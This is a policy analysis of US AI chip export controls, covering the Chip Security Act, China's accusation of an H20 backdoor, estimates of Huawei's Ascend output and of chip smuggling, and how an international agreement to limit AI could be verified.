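Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a House version with Foster as a cosponsor. The bill would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for advanced AI chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Legis1, a legislation tracker, the vote was 42–0.

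The bill is less strict than its supporters' talk of tracking suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, listed several mechanisms that would qualify:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular certificates from an American company that it still controls all the chips
- location checks based on signal timing
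- anything else the Commerce Department considers suitable.

The department would choose among them, so it could apply the law without electronically checking any chip's location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. The committee's version also gives the department a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

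The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, overstates one of the bill's protections when it claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area). The Commerce Department could not use that wording to demand a kill switch, but it would not stop a company from building one.

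In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster had nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds, which makes Foster's account more credible.

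By 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Both chambers still had to pass the final text.

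The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. China could not buy these chips during the ban even if it accepted tracking, so most of the tracking would apply to customers in other countries.

### The alleged backdoor in the H20

China made its main public accusation before any of these controls were compulsory. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had said it would allow H20 sales to resume after blocking them in April.

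The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "mature". Both reasons concern what someone could put in a chip, and the regulator published no suspicious code, network traffic or circuit from an H20.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He also argued against adding such features in future, citing the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA designed in the 1990s so that the government could get the keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the project failed.

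A manufacturer's denial is weak evidence, because Crypto AG's managers denied the truth for years. There are better reasons to doubt the accusation. Chinese engineers could examine the many H20s that Chinese companies already owned. If they had found a backdoor, Beijing could have published the proof and damaged Nvidia's business around the world. It might have kept the discovery secret to study or exploit the backdoor, but then it would have had little reason to summon Nvidia publicly.

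However, an examination could not prove that the H20 was safe, because the chip has tens of billions of transistors and its built-in software is hard for anyone but Nvidia to inspect in full. Nvidia had also once surprised American officials by using tiny fuses to change finished chips.

The regulator was partly right about tracking. Fleet Intelligence later showed that Nvidia's chips had the security functions needed for a location check, and that the company needed only software to use them. But customers know about Fleet Intelligence and install it themselves, so it is not a backdoor, and it does not support the claim about remote shutdown.

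Officials soon started discouraging purchases. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had sent notices urging companies not to use H20s, especially for government or national security work. Reuters reported that officials had asked large internet companies why they needed the H20 when they could buy Chinese chips. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the cyberspace regulator had told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November Reuters reported on guidance saying that new state-funded data centres should use only Chinese AI chips, and that those in early construction should remove any foreign ones.

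Security fears cannot explain all of this guidance. Fear of an H20 backdoor alone would have given regulators no reason to ask whether a Chinese chip would do, and the rule for state-funded data centres covers every foreign chip. Beijing also limited purchases of the more powerful H200 after Washington approved its sale. It wanted customers for Chinese chipmakers and less exposure to American export controls, and the backdoor allegation helped to justify both. The fear may still have been sincere, since American lawmakers were proposing to build controls into chips.

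Chinese officials also objected to the bills themselves, calling them a threat to global supply chains when senators moved to add the three measures to the defence bill in July 2026, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

### Security holes and lost customers

Supporters of location checks argue that they would let officials approve more exports with less risk of smuggling. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that the Commerce Department has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first sale (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says officials must therefore either restrict sales to countries such as Malaysia, which pushes honest buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve the sales and accept that many of the chips will be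 smuggled.

This is a good argument for selling to countries that smugglers pass through, but it is much weaker for China, because officials cannot learn from a location check whether a Chinese company is using its chips for a shopping website or for the military. To limit what China did with the chips, the United States would need usage reports or licences that expire, which are the controls that Chinese buyers have most reason to refuse.

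Critics such as Reber argue that any remote control creates a weakness that an attacker could use. The danger depends on the type of control. A location check only has to sign a number and send it back, so it need not read the customer's data or accept any commands. Badly written software could still give an attacker a way in, but that is true of all the other software on a server. Periodic licensing is far more dangerous, because anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and anyone who could block renewals could shut down companies and hospitals in friendly countries. There is a precedent in Juniper's firewalls, where intruders took over an NSA-designed random-number generator by changing a few numbers.

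Supporters usually reply, correctly, that an openly declared feature is not a backdoor. Outside experts can test a declared feature and report its flaws, and customers can agree to it in a contract or buy something else. A declared control can also deter smugglers and serve as a threat in negotiations, whereas a secret one works only until somebody finds it. The trackers hidden in shipments are closer to secret controls, although they don't change how the chips work.

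But openness does not remove China's main objection, which is that Washington might use the controls against it. Declaring a kill switch would confirm that Washington could turn the chips off, and it would not prove that they had no hidden features. The software that answers a location check will also need updates, which could add new functions later. Nvidia could reduce these fears by publishing the code and letting customers decide when to install updates, but a government that expects to be cut off in a crisis would still prefer chips that no American company can update.

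It is harder to say how many customers such controls would drive away. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology, and China's response suggests that even proposing them can hurt sales. The regulator cited the lawmakers' plans when it summoned Nvidia, less than three months after Cotton introduced his bill. However, Beijing had been replacing foreign technology for years, so it would probably have discouraged purchases of American chips anyway.

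Customers outside China have less to fear from the United States and fewer good alternatives to Nvidia. Nvidia evidently expects most foreign neoclouds to accept Fleet Intelligence, since it made the tool compulsory, although it may also have done so because it was under investigation and Huang was about to face questions from senators. If neoclouds in Malaysia and Singapore keep buying from Nvidia once the requirement begins, that will be better evidence about whether the requirement drives customers away than anything China has done.

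## What would the United States stop seeing if Chinese AI ran on Chinese chips?

If Chinese labs ran their AI on Chinese chips, the United States would lose its best measure of how much compute they have. Nvidia publishes its revenue, which outsiders can convert into a rough count of chips. They have nothing as reliable for Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, and estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to 1 million chips.

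The United States has already lost much of this visibility. The Wire China reports that Jensen Huang has said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. American export controls have also pushed Chinese buyers towards smugglers, whose sales are even harder to count than Huawei's output.

### Huawei's output in 2025

The US Commerce Department gave the lowest estimate. In June 2025 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes him as saying "at or below 200,000", so the figure was an upper limit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had used the same number for China as a whole, so Representative Bill Huizenga asked whether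 it covered Huawei or every Chinese chipmaker, and Kessler answered for Huawei.

In September, people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg they expected the company to produce up to 1 million dies in 2025 and 1.6 million in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies, so a million dies would make at most 500,000 910Cs.

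The same people expected only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025. Huawei had offered 200,000 to customers and reserved about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Those chips would use 600,000 dies. The other 400,000 may have gone into the older 910B, which needs only one, or stayed in storage. The plan for 2026 is easier to reconcile, because Huawei wanted 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies:

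600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1,600,000 dies

SemiAnalysis estimated a wider gap between dies and chips. It thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. McGuire cites these figures in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, but assumes 400,000 chips, the highest public estimate he accepted, and also 800,000, which he called aggressive. He used the higher figure to show that Huawei would trail far behind Nvidia even if it made twice as many chips as most analysts thought, not to forecast production.

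Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, has since estimated the 2025 total at 800,000 chips. The two figures represent different amounts of compute, because McGuire assumed that every chip was a 910C, while Epoch AI counts Ascends of all types. A 910B has less than half the processing power of a 910C, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used Epoch AI data to count about 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since the start of 2024.

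The highest figure came from Nvidia, which told the US government that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025.

| Source | Estimate for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend chips Huawei could make |
| SemiAnalysis, in McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | Finished chips, from up to 1.5 million dies |
| Bloomberg, in Gulf News | About 300,000 | 910Cs only, from up to 1 million dies |
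| McGuire | 400,000 or 800,000 | Two assumptions about 910C output |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Ascend chips of all types |
| Nvidia, in The Wire China | 1 million | AI chips Huawei would sell |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about where the dies came from. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American export rules. Bloomberg's figures included dies that Huawei already had in stock. If Kessler meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, his ceiling could be right even if Huawei finished many more chips in total.

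Memory is another reason the estimates differ. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC, which makes dies for Huawei in China, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave them all its advanced production lines. But Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory to finish the chips. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Analysts who think Huawei used much of this stockpile in 2025 will estimate higher production than those who think it was short of memory.

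The sources also had different interests. The Commerce Department was defending export controls that McGuire had helped to design. Nvidia wanted permission to sell to China, and its case was stronger if Huawei was already a capable chipmaker. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on chip policy, told The Wire China that Nvidia's own evidence suggested the opposite. Nvidia's report mentioned Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made chips, and Heim asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself.

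Sales revenue provides a rough check. The *Financial Times* put Huawei's 2025 AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion, according to *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (Tom's Hardware).

- With 200,000 chips, that is $37,500 per chip.
- With 800,000 chips, it is about $9,400 per chip.

Nvidia earned about $25,000 for each H100 or H200 it sold outside China, and DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100. A total of 200,000 chips looks too low because it would mean Huawei charged about 50 percent more than Nvidia for a weaker chip, which is unlikely. But Huawei's revenue may include complete servers or chips left over from 2024, and it excludes chips Huawei kept for itself, so it isn't enough to determine whether the right number is 400,000 or 800,000.

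This uncertainty affected policy. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Bloomberg reported that the decision took into account estimates that Huawei could produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) asked the Commerce Department for the evidence. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, doubted that China could make the 910C at scale "or at all" without foreign factories. He noted that TechInsights had opened a 910C and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The White House and the committee had access to far more intelligence than the public but still disagreed about whether Huawei could make millions of these chips or hardly any.

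### The newest figures, for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It reached that number by asking what memory Huawei could get for each model:

- 750,000 950PRs, with a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can supply
- 430,000 910Cs, with leftover Samsung memory and high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
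- 80,000 950DTs, with smuggled high-bandwidth memory

The total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report. Epoch AI is less sure of the mix of chips. Its estimate of 430,000 910Cs is well below the figure of a few million that reportedly influenced the White House.

To compare different chips, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips equal 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. An error of several hundred thousand chips would not change that comparison much. Such an error would matter more when judging what a particular Chinese lab could train, or when checking whether China had declared all its chips under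 an agreement.

On these figures, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will still contain foreign memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

### Nvidia's sales are easier to count

Estimates of Nvidia's output are much closer together. A revenue model by Epoch AI gives 4.3 million chips of the H100 generation through October 2025, and Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said 4 million. For the next generation, Blackwell, the model gives 2.54 million and Huang said 3 million. The model's estimates differ from Huang's figures by about 8 and 15 percent, whereas the highest estimate for Huawei in 2025 is five times the lowest. Epoch AI has no comparable revenue model for Huawei and instead combines outside analysts' estimates.

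ChinaTalk's estimates cover all the compute available to China, including chips it rents abroad. The author thought each range was 90 percent likely to contain the true number.

| Source of compute | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2 |
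| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3 |

ChinaTalk is most confident about lawful imports, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales, but it is more confident about Chinese-made chips than about smuggled American ones. Some Chinese chipmakers also publish figures. Cambricon's annual report for 2025 lists the number of units it made and sold, and ChinaTalk expects more information as other chipmakers go public and publish prospectuses. If Chinese AI came to depend on several listed companies, outsiders might be able to count its chips better than they can now.

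The range for Chinese-made chips is probably too narrow, though, because it relies on a single set of estimates for Huawei, which makes most of China's AI compute. Other analysts' estimates differ from that set by more than a factor of two.

### Smuggling blurs the count first

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of compute were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of it.

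Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted. These came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from two cases. American prosecutors say that people at Super Micro diverted equipment worth $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, which denies sending chips to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

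Any estimate of the total number of smuggled chips depends heavily on the share assumed to have been detected. If investigators have found 100,000, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 1 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI considered both rates plausible and used 25 percent as its middle value, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion.

The other method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number each sells. *The Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 dealers in 2024. Sales per dealer are also uncertain, and might range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gave a middle estimate of 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the first. The two estimates roughly agree, which is encouraging, but they draw on some of the same cases.

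One new case can change such estimates a lot. ChinaTalk raised its middle figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro charges became public.

Smuggled chips appear in Nvidia's worldwide revenue, but the United States loses track of where they went and who has them, much as it lost track of Western computers that Soviet agents bought through front companies. If China could have bought the same chips legally, they would have appeared in Nvidia's China sales, and export licences could have recorded the buyers. Blocking these sales therefore made China's compute harder to measure years before Huawei could replace Nvidia. Criminal cases recover some of the information, but usually a year or more late.

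### What would go

Sales and licence records show which Chinese companies buy American chips. Those records would end if Chinese AI switched entirely to Chinese chips, and Huawei would have the sales records instead.

Huawei would also work directly with the labs' engineers. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Nvidia's staff had done similar work with DeepSeek and learned from it how DeepSeek trained an earlier model. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs may share more about their models' designs with Huawei than Western labs would with a chip supplier, partly because they want China's own technology to succeed. The R2 failure became public, but outsiders may not hear about future failures.

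The United States would also lose the option of altering chips before delivery. There is no public evidence that it has ever altered AI chips, so nobody can say how much the loss would matter. American agencies could still alter smuggled memory and tools, much as the CIA reportedly did with goods meant for Soviet agents.

Nvidia learned little about Chinese chipmakers from supplying China, even though it sold to the same customers as Huawei for years. Its report to the US government contained no new modelling of Huawei's capabilities. The figures came from research groups, consultants and banks, including CSIS, SemiAnalysis and Morgan Stanley, so Nvidia was relying on much the same estimates as everyone else.

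### What would remain

Satellites can find large data centres regardless of who made the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Sites of that size stand out because they need large water-cooled plant, which is unusual for such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis, in which an image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

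Chinese chips could make sites easier to find. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of an H100, so a data centre would need about 20,000 of them to match 10,000 H100s. It would probably also need more electricity and cooling. But satellite images don't show which chips are inside or what the chips are doing. Electricity records could show a large load that stays constant day and night, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads, and Chinese utilities would have to share the data.

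Toolmakers' sales to China also help analysts estimate how many silicon wafers SMIC can process. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. These estimates give only an upper limit on SMIC's AI chip output, because it can use the same lines for phone processors. Analysts can use this method for as long as Chinese factories need foreign tools, and Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, before 2030.

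Teardowns show how a chip works and where its parts came from, but not how many chips exist. Analysts can sometimes learn about a chip's parts from a photograph alone. Epoch AI examined a picture said to show Huawei's 950PR and saw that the memory was too far from the main dies to be high-bandwidth memory. That helped explain how Huawei could make so many of these chips despite its memory shortage.

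Chinese companies also publish a lot. Huawei has announced the specifications of its planned chips years ahead. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly written that compute is its biggest constraint, most recently in the paper for its V3.2 model. Many Chinese labs release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers can test what these models can do and, if they know a model's size and how much data it was trained on, estimate the compute used to train it.

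A second ChinaTalk author used this kind of evidence to estimate China's compute from how much the country would need to train and run its models. The estimate was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as the total from counting chips. The two authors worked independently until they compared results at the end. The close match may be luck, since ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within a factor of ten. But the method doesn't depend on who made the chips, so it would still work if all of them were Chinese.

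The United States would also still have human sources and intercepted communications, which could provide information about intentions that chip sales never could, though how much they provide is secret.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing could reduce what Chinese companies publish. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The controls would cover deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps.

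As drafted, these rules would leave most of the public evidence in place. Americans could keep studying the models and papers they already have, and could test new models online. But even a simple licence requirement would let officials delay a future open-weight model or keep a new cluster design out of a paper. Testing a model through a website also reveals less than downloading it, because the user can't examine its size or structure. The rules wouldn't affect what the United States learns from satellites, teardowns or spies.

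### Checking an agreement to limit AI

The missing information would matter most if the United States and China agreed to limit AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such an agreement. The draft would ban anyone from keeping AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored site. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000. To enforce this limit, inspectors would need to know about nearly every AI chip in both countries.

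Looking for secret data centres would not be enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had the chips. Such a cluster would use about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. With improvements in distributed training, twenty of these clusters in different places could work together like one data centre with 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state willing to break a treaty would accept 30 percent higher costs to do this.

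They therefore prefer *chip accounting*, tracking chips from the factory to the data centre so that hidden stocks show up as a shortfall. This is practical because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Nvidia, TSMC and a few memory companies in the United States and friendly countries hold most of the records for American-designed chips. The records for Huawei's chips are in China, and Washington has no legal power to demand them.

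Suppose that China declared 300,000 Ascend chips for 2025, in line with Bloomberg's figure for the 910C, but had really made the 800,000 that Epoch AI estimates:

(800,000 − 300,000) ÷ 5,000 = 100 hidden clusters

American negotiators could not confidently call the declaration false, because credible estimates would support it. Counting high-bandwidth memory would help them check it, since only two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, are starting to mass-produce it. But this count would miss Huawei's 950PR chip, which uses ordinary memory and accounts for half of the company's expected output in 2026.

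The problem is mainly chips made before an agreement starts. Once inspectors could enter SMIC's factories, they could count new chips there as easily as anywhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if all new production is controlled, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the beginning.

Smuggling has already made even American chips difficult to count. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners. Chinese self-reliance would add a second stock of chips whose size is uncertain, and which would grow each year the two countries went without an agreement.

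If China used American chips, Nvidia could build in checks on whether China was keeping an agreement, but China would have little reason to trust them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip checks. China's regulator accused Nvidia of having a backdoor in the H20 even with no treaty at stake, and China would have more to fear from a chip designed to report violations. The United States would be just as suspicious of Huawei's checks. Scher and Thiergart think chips secure enough for this would take at least two years to develop, and both sides would still need to be convinced that nobody had added a backdoor.

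Baker and colleagues describe alternatives that would work with either country's chips. A device that both governments could examine would record the data passing between chips and check whether it fits the work the owner has declared. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the chips used. Engineers could attach these devices to existing chips, so neither side would have to trust the chipmaker, but many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat. Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start sooner, though their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

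China would also need a way to check American chips, and it has never had supplier access to Nvidia's production. It would presumably ask for inspectors at TSMC and in American data centres. If Washington agreed, it could demand the same access to SMIC and Huawei, which would give it a better count of Chinese chips than Nvidia's sales did.

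## Is preserving access and leverage a good reason to keep selling?

Access and leverage are a weak reason to sell China advanced AI chips, partly because Beijing has not let its companies buy many of them. President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025. Eleven months later, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter mainland China. Advocates of selling also talk far more about market share than intelligence.

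### The case for selling

Michael Daugherty, who runs a cyber education foundation, argued in RealClearMarkets that when rivals rely on American chips, software and infrastructure, Washington keeps "visibility, influence, and the ability to shape global standards".

There is a reasonable case that selling chips to Chinese labs gives the United States intelligence, leverage and influence over technical standards. A lab that buys from Nvidia leaves records with a company that American officials can question, and Nvidia's records of its work with DeepSeek show how detailed those can be. Losing the chips would hurt the lab, so Washington can threaten to cut them off. The lab's engineers also write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which helps keep American tools the standard for AI developers everywhere. Daugherty adds that developers who rebuild their software around other chips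 rarely go back. If so, customers lost by ending sales would be hard to win back, and since the United States can always stop selling later, it has a reason to wait.

Most advocates of selling make a commercial case instead. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said on a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, similarly argues that a shortage of American chips will make China invest more in its own. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, so customers there might also choose its AI chips once they are nearly as good as American ones. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip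 Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), adds that American chip companies need foreign revenue to pay for research.

Daugherty mentions visibility but gives no example of anything the United States has learned from selling a chip, and Brookings and ITIF do not discuss intelligence. Daugherty mainly compares chips to the dollar, which gives Washington influence because so much of the world relies on it. But chips, unlike the dollar system, are not a hub that customers must keep using.

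*Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, more aptly compares AI chips to generators. A power company can monitor its customers' consumption and cut them off, but a generator's maker has no control over what the owner runs on it.

### More compute for Chinese labs

Selling chips would strengthen Chinese AI immediately, whereas any benefit from dependence would come later. In *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, Smith and Burack (2025) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, stress the immediate gain to China. They point out that DeepSeek's founder has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

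An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 but more memory, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to equal 880,000. Letting the Hong Kong chips in would give Chinese companies as much extra processing power as about eight months of Huawei's expected production.

Some of that compute would probably help the Chinese military. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, reports that DeepSeek's models appear repeatedly in the military's procurement documents (*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, 2026). Daugherty argues that many military applications depend more on specialised systems and good integration than on the best training chips. Bresnick partly agrees, since computer vision often doesn't need advanced hardware, but he thinks advanced hardware is needed to run large language models and to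 combine data from many sensors.

China's military purchases also test the visibility argument, because they date from a time when China depended almost completely on American AI chips. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, by Gregory Allen, describes a CSET review of 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, in which every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. American companies were obeying the rules against selling to the military, but Chinese resellers were passing the chips on to it.

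Even when China had almost no alternative to American chips, American suppliers' records were a poor guide to the customers Washington most wanted to identify. Nvidia's records would have listed the resellers rather than the military units. The researchers found the purchases in contracts that the Chinese military itself had published.

### China's plans before 2022

Brookings and ITIF argue that export controls push China towards self-reliance. Allen replies that China had chosen self-reliance long before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. In 2014 China announced more than $100 billion in subsidies for its chip industry, and a 2015 national plan aimed to replace most imports in important industries. Smith and Burack add that in 2020 Xi Jinping personally told government and industry to end their reliance on foreign technology.

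However, CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that Chinese companies did not necessarily want what their government wanted. Beijing had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign ones were generally better. The government wanted domestic producers to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30 percent. The export controls gave companies their own reason to switch, since any of them might suddenly lose its foreign supplier.

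The best evidence for this comes from the market for chipmaking machines. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had about 10 to 15 percent of their home market. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. State subsidies and purchasing orders contributed, but they had existed for years without such a rapid increase.

This is awkward for ITIF, which wants to keep the controls on chipmaking machines because it thinks it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". If export controls caused the switch to Chinese tools, the controls that ITIF supports were part of the cause.

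The figures for AI chips are less informative. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. But their share would rise whenever the US or Chinese government kept Nvidia out, even if Chinese factories made no more chips.

Brookings's argument also assumes that Nvidia's sales would take customers from Huawei. They probably would not at the moment, because Huawei is short of memory for its best chips and Chinese demand exceeds what domestic companies can supply. An H200 sold to Alibaba would mostly add to China's compute and leave Huawei's revenue about the same.

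If Huawei overcomes its memory shortage, competition from Nvidia could reduce Huawei's sales and slow its investment, as Brookings expects. But Beijing would then have even less reason to let Nvidia compete.

ITIF's point about research money has also lost force. It was writing in 2025, when Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion loss from restrictions on the H20. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China out of total revenue of $115.8 billion:

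2.4 ÷ 115.8 = about 2 percent

Nvidia's total revenue had still risen 103 percent in a year. China could become a much larger customer if both governments allowed it, but Nvidia does not need Chinese sales to fund its next chips.

### Can software keep customers?

CNAS accepts that CUDA makes leaving Nvidia difficult. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades building it, and a lab that switches chips has to rewrite software and retrain its engineers. But some of the best American labs have switched without political pressure to do so. Anthropic first trained Claude on Nvidia chips and then moved most of its computing to chips designed by Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind also started with Nvidia and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips.

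The comparison with Chinese labs is imperfect, because Anthropic and Google had excellent chips to move to. DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips and had to go back to Nvidia. The American examples show that labs can overcome the software problem, but not that Huawei's hardware is good enough.

It shows signs of improving. Bresnick notes that the Chinese company Zhipu AI has released a model trained on domestic chips. CUDA may therefore delay Chinese labs' switch by some years, but it is unlikely to prevent it once Huawei can supply enough good chips.

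### A threat Beijing already expects

A threat to stop selling works only if the customer believes that cooperating will keep supplies coming. Beijing has little reason to believe this. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American rules, but Washington blocked it in April 2025, said in July that it would allow sales again, and in August demanded 15 percent of the revenue.

Bresnick argues that China now expects the United States to cut it off at any time, so pausing the restrictions will not persuade it to stop subsidising its own chips. Lohn similarly told the congressional commission that Beijing may fear losing foreign technology in a crisis. That is when Washington would most want to use its leverage, and China is preparing for it.

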